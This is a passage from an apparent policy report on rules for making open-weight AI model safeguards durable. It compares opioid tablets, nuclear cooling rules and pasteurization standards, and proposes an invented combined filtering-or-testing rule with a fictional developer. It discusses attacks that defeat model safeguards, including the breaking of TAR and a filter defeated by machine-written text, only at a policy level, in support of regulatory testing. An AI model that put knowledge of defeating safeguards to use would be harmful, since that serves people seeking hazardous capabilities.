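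But when Cicero's team questioned 103 people in more detail, 66% said they had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. Another 24% had found a way to defeat the new tablet. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula later found that heroin deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been common before the change. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power concluded in 2019 that each opioid death the new tablet prevented had been replaced by a heroin death.

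That exact exchange is hard to establish, because the supply of heroin was changing in the same years and illicit fentanyl soon spread through it. But the two groups of economists used different comparisons and both found that substitution was large, so the direction of the effect seems fairly reliable. The laboratory and liking studies had correctly shown that the tablet was harder to abuse, but they couldn't show how its users would respond.

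In 2012, Endo introduced a harder-to-crush version of a second painkiller, Opana ER. People who had snorted the old version began injecting the new one, and shared needles contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana. The FDA had refused to let Endo call the product abuse-deterrent, and in 2017 Endo took it off the market at the agency's request.

Anyone drafting a durability standard should worry about substitution. If Model M passes but a foreign developer releases an equally capable model without lasting safeguards, a determined attacker will use the foreign model and the standard will achieve little. Switching to that model probably wouldn't make matters worse, as the switch to heroin may have done for some users, because it is no more dangerous than an unprotected Model M would have been. The standard still helps if the alternatives are much weaker. The regulator should measure the best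 available substitute each year and publish the capability gap between it and the compliant models, since most of the benefit depends on that gap.

### When a result-based rule can work

A workable rule first needs a result that officials can measure. A participant in a workshop reported on by Coglianese and colleagues warned that when officials have to rely on predictions instead, a company may honestly interpret its own analysis in the way that makes its product look safe. The participant called this "legitimate self-delusion". The three cases suggest that a workable rule also needs an adversary who doesn't change much, failures that show up quickly, and inspectors who understand what they are inspecting.

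| Condition | Medicine bottles | New Zealand buildings | Opioid tablets | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable result | Yes | No, for keeping water out | Yes for the tablet, less so for total abuse | Partly |
| Stable adversary | Yes | Rain is stable, but building materials changed | No, users switched drugs or methods | No |
| Failures show quickly | Yes, in calls to poison centres | No, leaks took years to appear | Mostly, within a few years | Yes for safeguards, perhaps not for misuse |
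| Competent inspectors | Yes, with a simple script | No | Yes | A few |

Open-weight models only partly meet the condition that the result be measurable. Testers can score a model's knowledge of hazardous biology after an attack on its safeguards, which gives a far more precise standard than New Zealand's code had for rain. They can't measure the chance that the model will help someone carry out a biological attack, so setting the limit still depends on expert judgment. A company that chooses the test attack, the comparison and the limit itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, could easily fall into the kind of self-delusion the workshop described.

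The adversary is the weakest point in the comparison with open-weight models. People who attack a model's safeguards can publish better methods, and their attacks get stronger as computing gets cheaper. Neither is true of the four-year-olds that child-resistant bottles are meant to stop. A rating like those for safes and certified security products is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't limit what later attackers can do.

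Failures of the safeguards themselves tend to appear quickly. Other researchers broke TAR within four months of its publication, whereas some New Zealand owners lived with rotting walls for years. But quick discovery depends on skilled people having the time and money to attack each new model, and they are more likely to study a famous one. Misuse could stay hidden until someone attempts an attack, and even then investigators may not learn which model the attacker used. Early discovery also helps less than it does with walls or tablets, because nobody can repair or recall the released copies.

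The people competent to inspect these safeguards work mostly at AI companies, universities and a few government institutes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission solved its staffing problem by writing a test script so exact that it includes what the tester says to the children. Automated suites such as TamperBench could similarly reduce the need for specialists when testing basic attacks. Adaptive attacks still require a specialist, and a regulator would have to compete with some of the best-paying employers in the world to hire one.

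Advice from other fields doesn't clearly support requiring a technique either. In *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a 2018 review for the British government, Decker finds that goal-based rules seem best suited to fast-moving, innovative sectors, while some regulators prefer detailed rules where the hazards are obvious or the risks high. Open-weight models fit both descriptions. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that design standards might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. The risk from open-weight models may be high enough, but nobody yet knows whether filtering works well in the most capable ones.

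A rule that only requires developers to run the attacks and publish the results needs just two of the four conditions, a meaningful score and someone competent to obtain it. A rule that sets a pass mark needs all four, because it allows a permanent release based on a test against today's attackers.

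## Rules that accept either a listed method or a test

Under a combined rule, the regulator lists methods that count as compliance, and a developer can use another method after proving by test that it works as well. This is meant to reduce two problems. A developer that must pass a test may learn only at the end of training that its model has failed, while one that must use a particular method may comply fully and still leave the public unprotected.

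Rules that accept either a listed method or a test are common. Decker found that regulators rarely use either approach alone, and sometimes pair a broad goal with a safe harbour, which protects a firm from penalties or liability as long as it does certain things. The effect of these rules depends heavily on what the regulator lists, and American regulators have made very different choices for nuclear reactors, milk and juice.

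### Cooling a reactor after a pipe breaks

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear power plant, the water that cools the fuel escapes. The fuel keeps giving off heat even after the chain reaction stops, so an emergency system has to pump in more water. The fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding. If the cladding gets too hot, it reacts with steam, which makes it brittle and releases hydrogen.

The US rule sets fixed limits in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. After any such accident, the cladding must get no hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), and oxidation must consume no more than 17% of its thickness. The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool.

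Operators can't test a working reactor by breaking its pipes, so they have to show by calculation that it would stay within the limits. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission prescribed the calculation in a document called Appendix K. According to *Final Rule* (Travers, 2000), a paper for the commission's successor, operators had to assume, among other things, that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, that the leftover heat was 20% above the industry standard's figure, and that the emergency equipment had suffered its most damaging single failure.

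The Commission began by prescribing a method because it knew so little about how well emergency cooling would work. In early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested it on a nine-inch, electrically heated model of a core, and about 90% of the emergency water bypassed the core and left through the simulated break. The Commission issued interim limits that June and opened a full rulemaking in November, according to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). By April 1973 the hearing had lasted 122 days and filled more than 22,000 pages, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The staff used experiments on brittle cladding to cut the proposed temperature limit from 2,300 °F to 2,200 °F and to add the limit on oxidation. Without an accurate way to predict how hot a real core would get, the staff could still make operators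 use assumptions that erred towards a hotter one.

By 1988, research had shown that real temperatures would be much lower than the prescribed calculation suggested. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Atomic Energy Commission's successor, then opened a second route, which it explained in the Federal Register (1988). An operator could calculate what would realistically happen, check the method against experiments, estimate the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. For temperature, the NRC accepted

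T₉₅ ≤ 2,200 °F

where T₉₅ is the temperature that the core has an estimated 95% chance of not exceeding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prescribed calculation gives 2,150 °F, while a realistic one gives 1,600 °F with a standard deviation of 150 °F. If the errors follow a normal curve, T₉₅ is 1,600 + 1.645 × 150, or about 1,850 °F. The plant passes either way, but the realistic calculation reveals 350 °F to spare, and the operator could use some of that to run at higher power.

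The NRC let operators keep using the 1974 method indefinitely. It considered both routes safe, and many commenters had argued that plants with nothing to gain shouldn't have to pay for a new analysis. Other plants could gain a lot from one, since the NRC estimated that a 5% increase in power would be worth between $18 million and $127 million, depending on the plant. The NRC expected to spend about one staff-year reviewing each general method, and then to review individual plants quickly.

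The method listed in Appendix K is a calculation for proving safety, and an operator that uses it still has to stay below 2,200 °F. The closest equivalent for open-weight models would be a standard set of attacks with pessimistic assumptions, which every developer could use in place of a custom test. A rule that listed a safeguard, such as pretraining-data filtering, would be different because a developer could comply without anyone measuring what an attacker can get out of the model.

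The reactor rule also had a known margin of safety, which the NRC relied on when research showed that one of the listed formulas could overstate how well water carries heat away. The NRC took the formula off the list but let existing users keep it until they made changes that lowered their calculated temperature by 50 °F or more. This was reasonable because the rest of the calculation was conservative enough to cover the error. A regulator that found a flaw in a listed safeguard for AI models would have no such margin. Deleting whole scientific fields from the training data might provide one, but nobody has shown that it would in a leading model.

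A 95% chance of staying below the limit is reassuring for an accident such as a broken pipe, which the NRC considered very unlikely anyway. But someone attacking a model will look for the cases that exceed the limit, so a limit on hazardous capability has to apply to the worst attack that testers can find.

The rule's later history shows why it's important to record the reasons for a requirement. By the late 1990s, better instruments could measure a reactor's power to within less than 2%, and operators wanted to drop the assumption of 102% power. According to Travers, the staff looked for the original reason for the 2% but couldn't find a clear one in the record. The rule's limits have also been hard to change. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new ones to reflect recent research, but the rule in force in July 2026 still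 had the old figures.

### Heating milk and killing germs in juice

American milk rules list the temperatures and times a dairy can use to pasteurize milk, such as 145 °F for 30 minutes or 161 °F for 15 seconds. The dairy doesn't have to prove that this heating kills germs, and an inspector can check the temperature and time from a thermometer and a chart. But health officials had to change the list in the 1950s, raising the 30-minute temperature from 143 °F to 145 °F, after research showed that the germ that causes Q fever could survive the old treatment.

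Juice makers have to achieve a result instead. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process controls* requires a "5 log" reduction in germs, which means

log₁₀(germs before / germs after) ≥ 5

or a 100,000-fold fall. Juice that started with 1,000 dangerous bacteria per millilitre could have no more than one per 100 millilitres afterwards. The processor can use heat, ultraviolet light, high pressure or anything else that works. The reduction has to last for the juice's shelf life, even if people store it somewhat carelessly.

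The rule applies to the most resistant dangerous germ likely to occur in the juice. If a tougher germ starts turning up in apple juice, processors have to deal with it without waiting for an amendment, whereas dairies had to wait for one with Q fever. A durability standard could likewise require testers to use the strongest published attack that fits the budget.

The juice rule also accepts some methods without proof of the result. A processor that makes juice shelf-stable with a single heating step only has to file a copy of the heating process, as does one that makes concentrate with heating that covers every ingredient. Citrus processors who treat the surface of the fruit instead of the juice must use clean, undamaged fruit picked from the tree. They must also test their product regularly for ordinary E. coli, according to FDA guidance. Requiring more evidence for a less direct treatment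 seems sensible for AI safeguards too.

Food scientists can compare a listed method with a new one because heat kills germs at a fairly predictable rate. If a given temperature kills 90% of a germ in D seconds, then t seconds give a reduction of about

t / D log

so a 5-log reduction takes 5D seconds. No such formula connects the share of hazardous documents that a filter deletes with the number of training steps an attacker needs. A developer that claims its method is as good as filtering would therefore have to show this by putting both through the same attacks.

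Before the full juice rule, the FDA required warning labels on juice that hadn't had a 5-log treatment, under a 1998 rule described in its *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001). A label is less useful on an open-weight model. The person who reads a juice label is usually the one at risk, but a warning that a model has weak safeguards might attract people who want to misuse it.

### Safe harbours for AI developers

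In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposed a safe harbour for open weights that would give AI companies antitrust protection in exchange for releasing models. It does not list accepted safeguards. Leading AI companies want the protection because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and they want to work together against theft and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Under *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, companies that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models largely because they are cheap and because American companies release open models too irregularly to plan around.

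Antitrust protection could be valuable to AI companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports real concern within leading companies that working with rivals on safety could draw scrutiny from antitrust regulators. But Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. If a bill like that passed without requiring companies to release open models, the institute would have much less to offer in return for releasing them.

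The proposal sets a performance test for safeguards, but its summary doesn't specify whether evaluators would fine-tune the models or what score would count as a pass. The schedule could also pressure evaluators, since failing a model would delay a release promised to the public.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that critics of regulating open models, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, feared regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. That complaint applies here too, because antitrust protection is worth most to those companies, and a university that passed the same evaluation would gain little from it. Small companies, though, would get better models to build on. A more serious objection is that offering this protection gives companies an extra reason to publish weights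 that an easy evaluation might wrongly pass.

The European Union's product laws come closer to a true combined rule. They state a requirement, and the European Commission asks standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard" for meeting it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard, a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", so authorities treat it as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove that its product meets the requirement.

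The AI Act applies this approach to general-purpose models. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can rely on the Code of Practice. A developer that follows neither has to convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate. A developer that follows a standard is presumed to comply only with the duties that the standard covers, so following a standard on filtering wouldn't establish that it had secured its model against hackers.

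For open weights, much would depend on how quickly the authorities could end the presumption. Evidence against a listed method might appear within days, but formally withdrawing a standard's status could take much longer. Companies also play a large part in writing European standards, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission wrote Appendix K itself after a public hearing.

### A combined rule for Model M

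A combined rule for Model M could require filtering by default but let developers use other methods if they agree to a harder test. The clause and its numbers are invented.

> 1. The developer shall filter hazardous biology from every stage of training. Its classifier shall miss no more than 5% of the hazardous documents in a sample that the regulator keeps secret.
> 2. Before release, an independent tester shall run 20 listed attacks on the final weights, each of up to 10,000 steps. The worst score shall be no more than five percentage points above the comparison model's.
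> 3. A developer may use another method if it tells the regulator before pretraining. The tester shall then run 60 attacks, including at least 20 designed to defeat that method. The same limit applies.
> 4. Filtering comes off the list after 12 months unless the regulator commissions new attacks and filtering withstands them.
> 5. If two independent laboratories defeat the listed method, the regulator shall suspend it, and any model still in training shall withstand their attack.

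A cheaper version would require a test only for departures from the listed method, as the milk rule does. That would be hard to justify at present, because heating milk to 161 °F has much the same effect in every dairy, but filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance* and made little visible difference to gpt-oss. The tester should therefore attack every model. The test can be shorter for a filtered model because the regulator has already checked its filter.

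Suppose Heron, an invented company with 60 employees, plans to spend $20 million on training an open model. It assumes that each attack will cost $5,000 and that filtering will add 0.83% to the training cost, the share O'Brien and colleagues estimated for their classifier.

| Cost to Heron | Listed filter | Another method |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | $166,000 | None |
| Attacks | $100,000 (20) | $300,000 (60) |
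| Specialists to design attacks | None | $250,000 |
| Total | $266,000 | $550,000 |

Heron filters its first model, which stays below the limit in all 20 attacks, and the company publishes the weights.

Heron wants to sell vaccine laboratories a version of its second model that understands viruses. It uses GRAM and plans to delete the module that holds the virology before publishing the weights. Because GRAM needs text that the listed filter would remove, Heron tells the regulator that it will use another method. The public version fails the test when the 48th attack pushes it three points over the limit. Heron discovers that the rest of the model learned too much virology from mislabelled papers. It can still share the model with vetted researchers, but a public release would mean paying for another training run, so a failure could cost far more than the test. Heron could have reduced the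 risk by testing a small version first, though small models don't always predict how large ones will behave.

If a retrained model passes, the regulator should have another laboratory replicate the result and then consider listing GRAM. Later developers could then use GRAM without the longer test, much as the NRC reviewed a general method once and then handled each plant quickly. Heron would in effect have paid for its competitors' approval, so the regulator might reasonably pay for part of the first test.

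Ten months after Heron's first release, two laboratories defeat the listed filter with text written by another company's model, and the regulator suspends the filter. Heron's third model is halfway through training and now has to withstand the new attack. Heron's first model remains available, with whatever warning the hosting sites attach.

### Where the combination could fail

A developer with two routes may pick the easier one. Suppose each route would wrongly pass 10% of unsafe models, and the errors are independent. A developer that could try one route and then the other would get 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of its unsafe models through. If every model had to pass both, only 1% of unsafe models would get through. The clause for Model M limits this problem by requiring Heron to choose a route before pretraining and by requiring tests of filtered models as well, but a developer that understands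 the hazard poorly could still choose the method that the tester understands least.

The listed method may also become the only one that most companies use. In 2000, 12 years after the NRC allowed realistic calculations, most reactor operators still relied on Appendix K, according to Travers. Montgomery and colleagues similarly expect firms to innovate less under rules that allow an equivalent method than under a true performance standard, because they face extra uncertainty and the cost of finding an alternative. Relying on Appendix K did little harm because it was overcautious. But if every open-weight developer used the same filter, one new attack could defeat it on every model released that year.

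Some companies would still have good reasons to depart from the list. Reactor operators did so when they could sell more power, and a developer that serves biologists might do so to keep knowledge that the filter would delete. Companies without such customers would probably filter, even if a better safeguard were available. At each annual review, the regulator could compare the listed method with the alternatives and raise the standard if one of them worked better.

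The longer test could become more burdensome over time. Montgomery and colleagues quote Coglianese's account of American engine emissions tests, to which the Environmental Protection Agency added so many requirements that manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to understand them. A regulator could easily do the same by adding a new attack after every published failure. Replacing old attacks with stronger ones would keep the test at a manageable length.

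This would hurt small developers most. Decker reports that under goal-based rules, smaller firms sometimes do too much or too little to comply, and an industry of compliance consultants develops. A startup that spends $500,000 training a model could not afford Heron's $550,000 test, though attacks on a smaller model should cost less. In practice, the startup would have to use the listed filter.

The juice rule gave small businesses an extra year to comply and very small ones two. The FDA counted any company with fewer than 500 employees as small, a definition that would include many AI developers. Extra time is reasonable for juice because people soon drink the bottles produced in the meantime, but models released during a grace period would stay in circulation. A public testing service that charged developers according to their income would help small companies without lowering the standard.

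The rule could let developers that only adapt other people's models rely on the original developer's certificate, if they disclosed their own training data and the adapted model passed tests against a few of the listed attacks. A company that tuned Heron's first model to summarise hospital notes might then pay $25,000 for five attacks instead of paying for the full test.
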